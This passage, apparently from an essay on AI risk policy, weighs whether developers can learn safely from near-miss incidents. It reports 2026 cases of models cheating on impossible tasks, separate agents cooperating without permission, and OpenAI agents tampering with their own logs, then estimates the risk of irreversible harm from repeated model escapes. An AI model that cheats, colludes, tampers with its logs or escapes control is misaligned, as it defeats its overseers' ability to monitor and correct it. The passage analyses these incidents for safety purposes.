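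People who favour accident investigation can reply that most disasters are preceded by milder incidents. The 2026 incidents were minor compared with a catastrophe, and nobody died. They showed developers, more convincingly than any laboratory exercise had, that models given impossible tasks can cheat in dangerous ways, that separate agents can work together without permission, and that tests need the same monitoring as products.

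Companies learn less reliably from near misses than this suggests. Airlines in the study by Madsen and colleagues learned little from those that seemed harmless, and OpenAI treated the early signs in much the same way. AI incidents can also be harder to detect. A pilot knows when the plane has nearly hit a mountain, but Anthropic found its earliest incidents about three months after they happened, and OpenAI's agents had tampered with their own logs. Lessons may also go out of date quickly, because a new model can fail in ways the previous one couldn't.

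There is also a limit to how many near misses anyone can afford. Suppose each serious escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible damage, and the industry needs 20 escapes to learn how to prevent them:

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

If the chance is 1 in 20 per escape, the same education is far more dangerous:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Nobody knows the true chance, and it probably rises as models become more capable. Developers can lower the total risk by learning what they need from fewer escapes. If they had to stop after each escape until they understood it, and needed only two escapes instead of 20, the risk in the second case would fall sharply, to about 10%. That is still far too high for an irreversible disaster, so models that dangerous would need strong checks before anyone ran them.
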